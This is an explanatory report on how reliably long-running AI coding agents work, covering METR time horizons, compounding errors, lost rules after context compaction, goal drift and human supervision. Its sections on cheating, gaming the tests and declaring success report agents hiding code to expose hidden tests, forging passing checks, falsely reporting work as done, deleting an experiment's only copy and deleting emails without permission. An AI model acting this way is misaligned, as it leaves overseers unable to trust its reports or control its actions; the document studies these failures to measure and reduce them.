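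Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

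If most of this code had been badly broken, reverts would probably have risen. But developers supervised the work and submitted it to their company's review process, so this is weak evidence about code from an agent that runs for days by itself. AI may also not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The main estimate of the gain, which adjusts for company-wide changes each month, is 1.46 times.

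Revert rates also miss many problems, such as faults that nobody notices and faults that developers fix with a new pull request. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones from AI, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither revert rates nor bug-fix counts show whether the code has become harder to change.

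The merge rate is hard to interpret because reviewing changed at the same time. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge in April 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of human approval than one in early 2025.

The study period includes the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the company's records don't show which model each developer used. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was 12%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

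## How long a task can coding agents complete reliably?

On software tasks that a program can score, the strongest agent in METR's published series succeeds about half the time when the task would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and about 80% of the time when it would take roughly three hours. Agents do worse on real work. At OpenAI in October 2026, they completed slightly fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Nobody has a good measurement of the task length that agents can complete with 99% reliability, but for the models discussed here it is probably minutes at most.

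### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's later suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses them in four steps:

1. It pays skilled people to attempt each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
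2. It runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. A program scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, α sets the odds on a one-minute task, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling a task's length from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same proportion as doubling it from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the value at which they are four to one.

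The human times are less reliable than this suggests. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. The people were also unfamiliar with each project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

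### Why a seven-hour run can go with a 101-minute horizon

The three early runs that companies described mainly by their length all lasted far longer than the same models' 50% horizons:

| Model | Publicised run | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 101 minutes | 58–170 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | 122 minutes | 59–252 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | 162 minutes | 75–350 minutes |

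The horizons for the two Claude models come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, which lists Sonnet 4.5's horizon only for the original suite of 170 tasks. The third horizon comes from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Both columns can be right because the first is in machine hours and the second is in human hours. Opus 4's refactoring job may also have consisted of hundreds of small, independent changes that would each take a person minutes. METR would count these as many short tasks.

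A model can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. Suppose the refactoring really was a single task that would take a person seven hours, and that Opus 4's chance of success halved with every 101 minutes of human time. It would then succeed 2^(−420/101) of the time, or about once in 18 attempts, which is compatible with one reported success.

### The latest figures

Nguyen and Fithian note that the last model METR added to the Time Horizon 1.1 chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. The first three rows below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October. The last row comes from METR's own results.

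| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 3 h 06 min |

METR estimates Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's. The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether this is a real difference between the models. Still, a doubled 50% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that someone who needs an 80% success rate can delegate tasks twice as long.

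The figures also change when METR revises its methods. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to tdko, a forum commenter, the correction cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 and slightly raised the 80% horizons.

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the original suite, these doubling times were 165 and 109 days, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The January table predates the March correction.

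On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

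### The shortage of long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the agent fails. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest tasks at 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 60.6 hours, is about twice that length.

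Long tasks are expensive to add. Having four people attempt one 100-hour task would require up to 400 hours of paid work, and some of them would probably fail. METR also has to write a program that scores the result and is hard to cheat.

Even with more tasks, the curve might change shape. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Their estimates for the strongest models nearly match METR's. But they warn that difficulty could level off again or rise steeply for tasks longer than a day, and nobody can tell which from the existing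 data.

By September, METR was using a different kind of test for its newest evaluations. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026).

### When the agent cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend almost entirely on how METR treats cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

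R&D World lists the three estimates of Sol's 50% horizon:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The rule for scoring cheating can change the measured time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of about the same length. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails four times without cheating, and cheats three times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 43% if they are discarded, and 60% if they count as successes. Only the last rule puts the 50% horizon beyond that task length. Because the suite has so few long tasks, a few cheating runs can shift the upper end of the curve by a large factor.

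Each of the three rules can bias the result. Counting cheating as failure best shows how often the agent does the job as asked, but the agent may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success rewards behaviour that would be useless or harmful in a real project. Discarding the runs can skew the sample, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they can't otherwise solve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that doing so removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate could change with different prompts.

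### Two curves and a 30-hour task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human time that a task contains. Success then falls off like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

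p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests that this would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. By the same rule, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

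On the original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Ord's formula, with h = 289, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

A logistic curve (the kind METR uses) through both of METR's points has β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27), or about 0.405. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a third. The table compares the two curves:

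| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 1% | 26% |

The last row is an extrapolation beyond the data. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR could say little about how Opus 4.5 would do at 30 hours.

The difference between 1% and 26% comes entirely from the choice of curve, because both curves agree at 289 minutes. Across METR's interval for that figure, 110 to 1,268 minutes, Ord's formula gives chances from practically zero to 37%. With METR's current figures for Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours and 49 minutes), the two curves give 1% and 20%. For Opus 4.6 they give 18% and 37%, so the newer model would probably do better on a 30-hour task but would still be more likely to fail than succeed.

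Ord compared the curves by eye on six agents from 2025 or earlier and found that they fitted about equally well. His formula looks weaker for newer models, whose 80% horizons are between a fifth and a tenth of their 50% horizons, rather than the third his formula predicts. However, these ratios don't test the formula independently, because METR calculates both horizons from a logistic curve.

People's success rates also fall more slowly than the formula implies. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour ones. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gives 6.25%, and the correct figure strengthens his point. The slower decline may be because people are better at recovering from mistakes, or simply because the average mixes strong testers with weak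 ones.

### What 99% reliability would take

At 99% reliability, Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.2 minutes, and the logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. Both figures are also extrapolations, here toward very short tasks, and the 7-second figure is hardly believable. But neither curve supports the idea that an agent with a horizon of several hours can do several hours of work almost without fail.

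Under Ord's formula, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 2,070 hours, or roughly a working year, to complete 30-hour tasks 99% of the time. A logistic curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5 raises that to nearly 78,000 hours, or almost 40 working years. Future agents could reach 99% sooner if their success rates fell more steeply around the 50% point, with fewer failures on much shorter tasks.

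Such a claim would be hard to verify. Ruling out a success rate below 99% at the usual 95% confidence level would require an agent to complete 299 independent tasks without a failure. If METR timed four people on each of 299 thirty-hour tasks, the work would take nearly 36,000 person-hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. Faulty tasks are another reason. If 2% of tasks are impossible because of an error in the instructions or the scoring program, even a perfect agent can't score 99%. The same errors would hardly affect a 50% horizon.

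A claim of 99% reliability means little without the length of the tasks, the number of trials and the definition of success. For example, the 99% may refer to single steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

### Whether a second attempt helps

In METR's data, a 50% chance of success comes partly from agents always solving some tasks and never solving others, and partly from inconsistent results on the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

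GPT-5's six runs all had the same result on about two-thirds of these tasks, which would happen only 3% of the time if every run were a coin toss. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated runs had identical results for 83% of task-model pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Retrying a task helps less than an agent's average success rate suggests. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. GPT-5 got at least one success on only about two-thirds of the tasks, because it could not do some of them however often it tried. It succeeded on all six attempts at a third of the tasks, which would happen less than 2% of the time with coin tosses. An agent's record on similar jobs may therefore be a better guide to a new job than its average success rate.

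It also counts against reading Ord's formula literally, to mean that a run on each task fails at random with the same probability every minute. Ord accepts that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Averaging over tasks that differ in this way gives a curve that falls more slowly at long task lengths, as the logistic curve does.

There is less evidence on how consistent the newest models are. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. That figure comes from OpenAI, and the benchmark doesn't test coding. Raising the effort level may make an agent more consistent, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7 in the small study described earlier.

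### Reliability in real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agent doesn't have to deal with other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score. That fits what maintainers said about fixes that had passed all the tests. Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not be a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

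OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

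OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

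These rates also fall more slowly with length than Ord's formula predicts. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones, but agents achieved 35%. For March, the formula predicts 5%, but agents achieved 13%. This may be because researchers hand over a long task only when they think it suits an agent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. By his calculation, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

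Most of these large ratios depend on extrapolation. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. (Naam himself gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which would make the ratios 15 and 27.) Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in how fast the people work. Naam cites an estimate that a field expert can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, so 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time might equal more than two hours on METR's scale. That could account for most of the gap at OpenAI, but less of the one at Google. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, which would make the real gap larger.

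Naam is right that people can't use a METR horizon to decide how long a job to give an agent at work. His data are less convincing evidence that the horizons are wrong for the tasks they cover. An 80% figure for real work also depends heavily on how many requests are bad. If one request in ten is impossible as written, agents need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

In its November update, METR tested models on work that is even harder to score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

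## Why do long runs go wrong?

A long run gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and an uncorrected mistake often leads to more. Runs also fail when the agent loses track of an instruction, drifts from its goal or stops too soon, and sometimes when it finds a way to pass the tests without doing the job.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a job has 1,000 necessary steps, and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The general formula is:

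chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

Here e is the error rate per step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps.

| Error rate per step | Errors repaired | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | None | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |

In this formula, repairing nine errors in ten has exactly the same effect as making a tenth as many. Repair matters more in practice because it is often much easier to improve. A compiler or test suite can expose thousands of errors even if the agent is no more careful. The agents that ported Bun started with about 16,000 compiler errors and still finished.

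Errors in real runs aren't independent. One misread requirement can spoil every step that relies on it, while some errors do no harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs, most with each step labeled right or wrong. On software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one.

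At those rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong overall. Because the errors cluster, an agent would have a 43% chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without a mistake, compared with 25% if errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate. Clustering therefore leaves more runs free of errors, but it makes a run that has gone wrong harder to recover. The figures don't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task makes errors likely throughout.

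### After the first mistake

Agents can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. In the software runs, agents overlooked the first mistake when reasoning 76% of the time but solved the task 72% of the time. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software tasks, a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the fix. The two groups of runs also differed in their tasks and models, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

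Language models sorted 6,967 mistakes into categories. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of them, but only about a third of those were new faults. The rest followed from an earlier problem, often a false belief or a bad plan. New faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. In 84.1% of failed runs, the final step looked correct. The models often disagreed on the finest categories, so these broad patterns are more reliable than the detailed ones.

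The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes. When Scout chose among several complete runs of the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Repeating a week-long job several times would take a lot of compute, though, and choosing the best run can't undo damage outside the project. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

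None of these runs had more than about 200 steps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions, but developers took part in them. There seems to be no comparable step-by-step classification of unattended runs that last many hours.

### Errors in the agent's own history

A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, so a history full of mistakes can make another mistake more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

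Without thinking, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its attempts contained an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of attempts would still have been free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. They scored only whether the model correctly added the next number to the total it was given, so an old error didn't count again. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

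Thinking stopped earlier errors from lowering the Qwen3 models' accuracy, which stayed steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to find right answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that they worked out each turn without referring to their old answers. Telling models to recheck their work helped much less. Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new errors while checking.

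A reasoning model can still get stuck repeating itself within a single chain of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that each repetition makes the model more confident in the repeated passage, which makes the loop harder to leave. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem with tools in small models, which often repeat a call that has just failed.

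Sinha and colleagues also reduced self-conditioning by removing old turns from the history. That is safe when only the latest total matters, but a coding agent's errors remain in its files. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the history but not the files or database. They stopped agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

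| Change to the history | Remaining entries right without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a truthful note about the error | 51% | 66% |
| Rewrite the record as if the agent had saved the right value | 50% | 44% |

The truthful note was compared with an empty note of the same length, and the rewritten record with the original history. Both changes gave the new model the right value, but the rewritten record also indicated that the work was done. In 272 of the 319 cases, the wrong entry was one the model had to get right, so a false record could easily lead it to leave the error alone. The 24-step limit may explain part of the difference, since most attempts used every step. Still, this is fairly good evidence that current models do better with an accurate account of a mistake than with a history that hides it.

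### Lost and weakened instructions

When compaction drops a rule, the agent may break it without any sign of trouble. The compaction experiments described earlier counted the rules that summaries left out, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents did afterwards. Each of seven models received a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, did some ordinary work, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule.

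No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials. They broke the rule in 38% of trials when the summary had left it out, and in none when the summary had kept it. Violations rose most for arbitrary company rules, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for rules such as not revealing private data, which models often follow without being told.

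Chen's fix is to keep the rules outside the summary and put them back after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. Rules placed in the system prompt also survived, because the software in these tests did not compact the system prompt.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that repeating the rule only partly worked. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the next message cut this to 13%. Having the harness enforce important rules is probably safer. In the to-do app example, the harness could refuse any edit to the login files.

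Models may also follow instructions less reliably in a long context, even without compaction. Chen cites work by Gamage that found models follow prohibitions less well as a conversation grows. Chen's own tests found no such effect, but the uncompacted context in the length test was only 5,900 tokens, far shorter than in a typical long run.

### Drift from the goal

An agent can also gradually stop following instructions that are still in its context. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens, and all of them drifted to some degree. The results suggest that as the context grows, agents increasingly continue patterns from their own history.

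In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. They measured drift, in effect, as the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

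Thinking helped in some of these tests. When the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal with thinking enabled but consistently failed to switch with it disabled. A clearer prompt also helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini, which followed the goal consistently once the prompt stated that the goal applied to stocks the fund already held.

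These are small trading experiments with models from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence from coding is Lin's informal report that Cursor's agents still need periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. A fresh start removes the old conversation but not the old code, so a new session may still build on a design that no longer fits the goal. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long sessions in Claude Code and Codex and found that the models' manner changed, for example in how they answered when asked about their favourite programming language, but this doesn't show that they had lost track of the task.

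### Stopping early and declaring success

Agents often report that a job is finished when part of it is missing or wrong. In the study by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 tasks done, and in 393 of those a wrong value remained. The tool had confirmed only that it had saved each value, not that the value was right.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar confusion in software projects. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one in the pull request, and still reported "Done". In the study, 69.3% of the false or unsupported claims overstated what the work had achieved.

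Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run.

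Asking the agent to check again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes a developer who asked an agent to verify every part of a task. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and the feature worked. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database was missing a column.

A false claim in an agent's notes can carry over from one session to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where a resumed agent found a nearly finished task list but no changes to the code. The agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the job complete without editing anything. The suggested remedy is to accept a claim of completion only if it points to something a person or program can inspect, such as a commit and its test results.

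For agents that simply stop too soon, the best measured remedy is an outer loop that sends them back to unfinished work. Such a loop helped in all six harnesses in the *LoopsBench* tests described earlier, but it needs a reliable way to detect unfinished work.

### Gaming the tests

Sometimes an agent passes the tests without really solving the task. Training can encourage this, because a trick that passes earns the same reward as a real solution. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. The researchers saw this most often on open-ended tasks where no automatic check could expose the fake.

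The clearest experiment on the cause used the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro discussed earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from higher effort disappeared when the researchers removed access to the official fixes, so the gain had probably come from finding those fixes rather than solving the tasks.

The cheating on ProgramBench began before any compaction, so forgetting the rules isn't a good explanation. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead lead an agent to leave rules out of its summaries, since it has little reason to repeat a rule it is already breaking.

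The strongest remedy for gaming is to keep the answers and some of the tests where the agent can't reach them. Hidden tests can also reveal some of the gaming that remains.

### Do failures become less consistent?

An agent that fails in the same way every time probably needs a different fix from one that fails in a new way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are by splitting error into two parts:

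error = bias² + variance

Error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose a coding task has two tests. One agent always fails the first and passes the second 80% of the time. Another passes each test 40% of the time. Both average 40%, but variance accounts for 13% of the first agent's error and 40% of the second's.

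The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models many times on science questions, software tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer attempts, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question or task into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves had similar accuracy. Asking for more reasoning had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering incoherence in most models.

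Averaging answers reduced variance in proportion to their number. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average incompatible edits to a live database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to doubt that their measure can support this:

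- An agent that always fails because it lacks a skill counts as biased, although it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.
- An agent that pursues one wrong goal by different routes can fail different tests each time and count as incoherent.
- An agent that games the tests successfully has no measured error at all.

The researchers accept part of this. They chose tasks with clear targets, and they expect bias to dominate in very capable models if the training goal is wrong.

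METR's results also show that longer tasks don't always produce inconsistent failures. GPT-5's repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours mostly had the same result. If we apply the same formula to those runs, variance accounts for at most about 17% of the error. The finding that longer attempts are less consistent looks sound for the models and tasks in the study, but it is weak evidence about what future agents will want or do.

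### Which failures more thinking can fix

More thinking helps most when the agent already has the information it needs. In the to-do app example, thinking lets the agent reject a slow way of storing permissions before it writes any code. Thinking also helped Qwen3 with the running total, because each turn gave the model everything it needed to ignore the earlier errors.

Thinking can't recover a rule that exists nowhere in the agent's context or files. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out and in none when the researchers put it back. At best, more thinking might lead an agent to notice that it is missing something and ask the user. Asking doesn't help much if the user is asleep and the harness prompts the agent to keep going.

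A wrong test is even harder to deal with. Suppose the user wants only invited people to edit a list, but the test checks that anyone with the link can edit it. If the written requirements mention invitations, an agent that thinks carefully may notice the conflict and report it. If the test is the only description of the feature, more thinking will only help the agent build what the test checks for. Ten separate runs could all pass the test and still produce apps that let uninvited people edit the list.

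## What do long runs imply for supervision and for automated AI research?

Long runs let people approve fewer of an agent's individual actions, but someone still has to check the finished work, and checking can take more time than the agent saved. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, where an outside assessment put the pace of model improvement in October 2026 at about twice its earlier rate. Most of that gain seems to come from people working with agents rather than from agents working alone.

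### Can people supervise less?

Coding agents usually work for far less than 30 hours at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long each Claude Code turn lasted in interactive sessions before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, but it then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. These figures cover only interactive use, so we can infer little from them about jobs that a harness keeps running overnight.

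Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but the models, the product and the users' skill all changed in those months, so the figures don't show what would happen if people stepped in less.

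Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. New users let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to monitoring the work and intervening, which still requires a person's attention.

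In many of these exchanges, the user supplies something the agent would have to guess or wait for if it were working while the user slept. In 32% of interruptions, the user gave missing context or a correction. When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and sometimes to ask for a password or other access (12%).

Harder work also got less supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications from single tool calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether someone reviewed the work later.

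In October 2026, Anthropic, which uses agents more than almost any other company, published newer data on its own workforce. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' total working hours passed those of human staff in March, but agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

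### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

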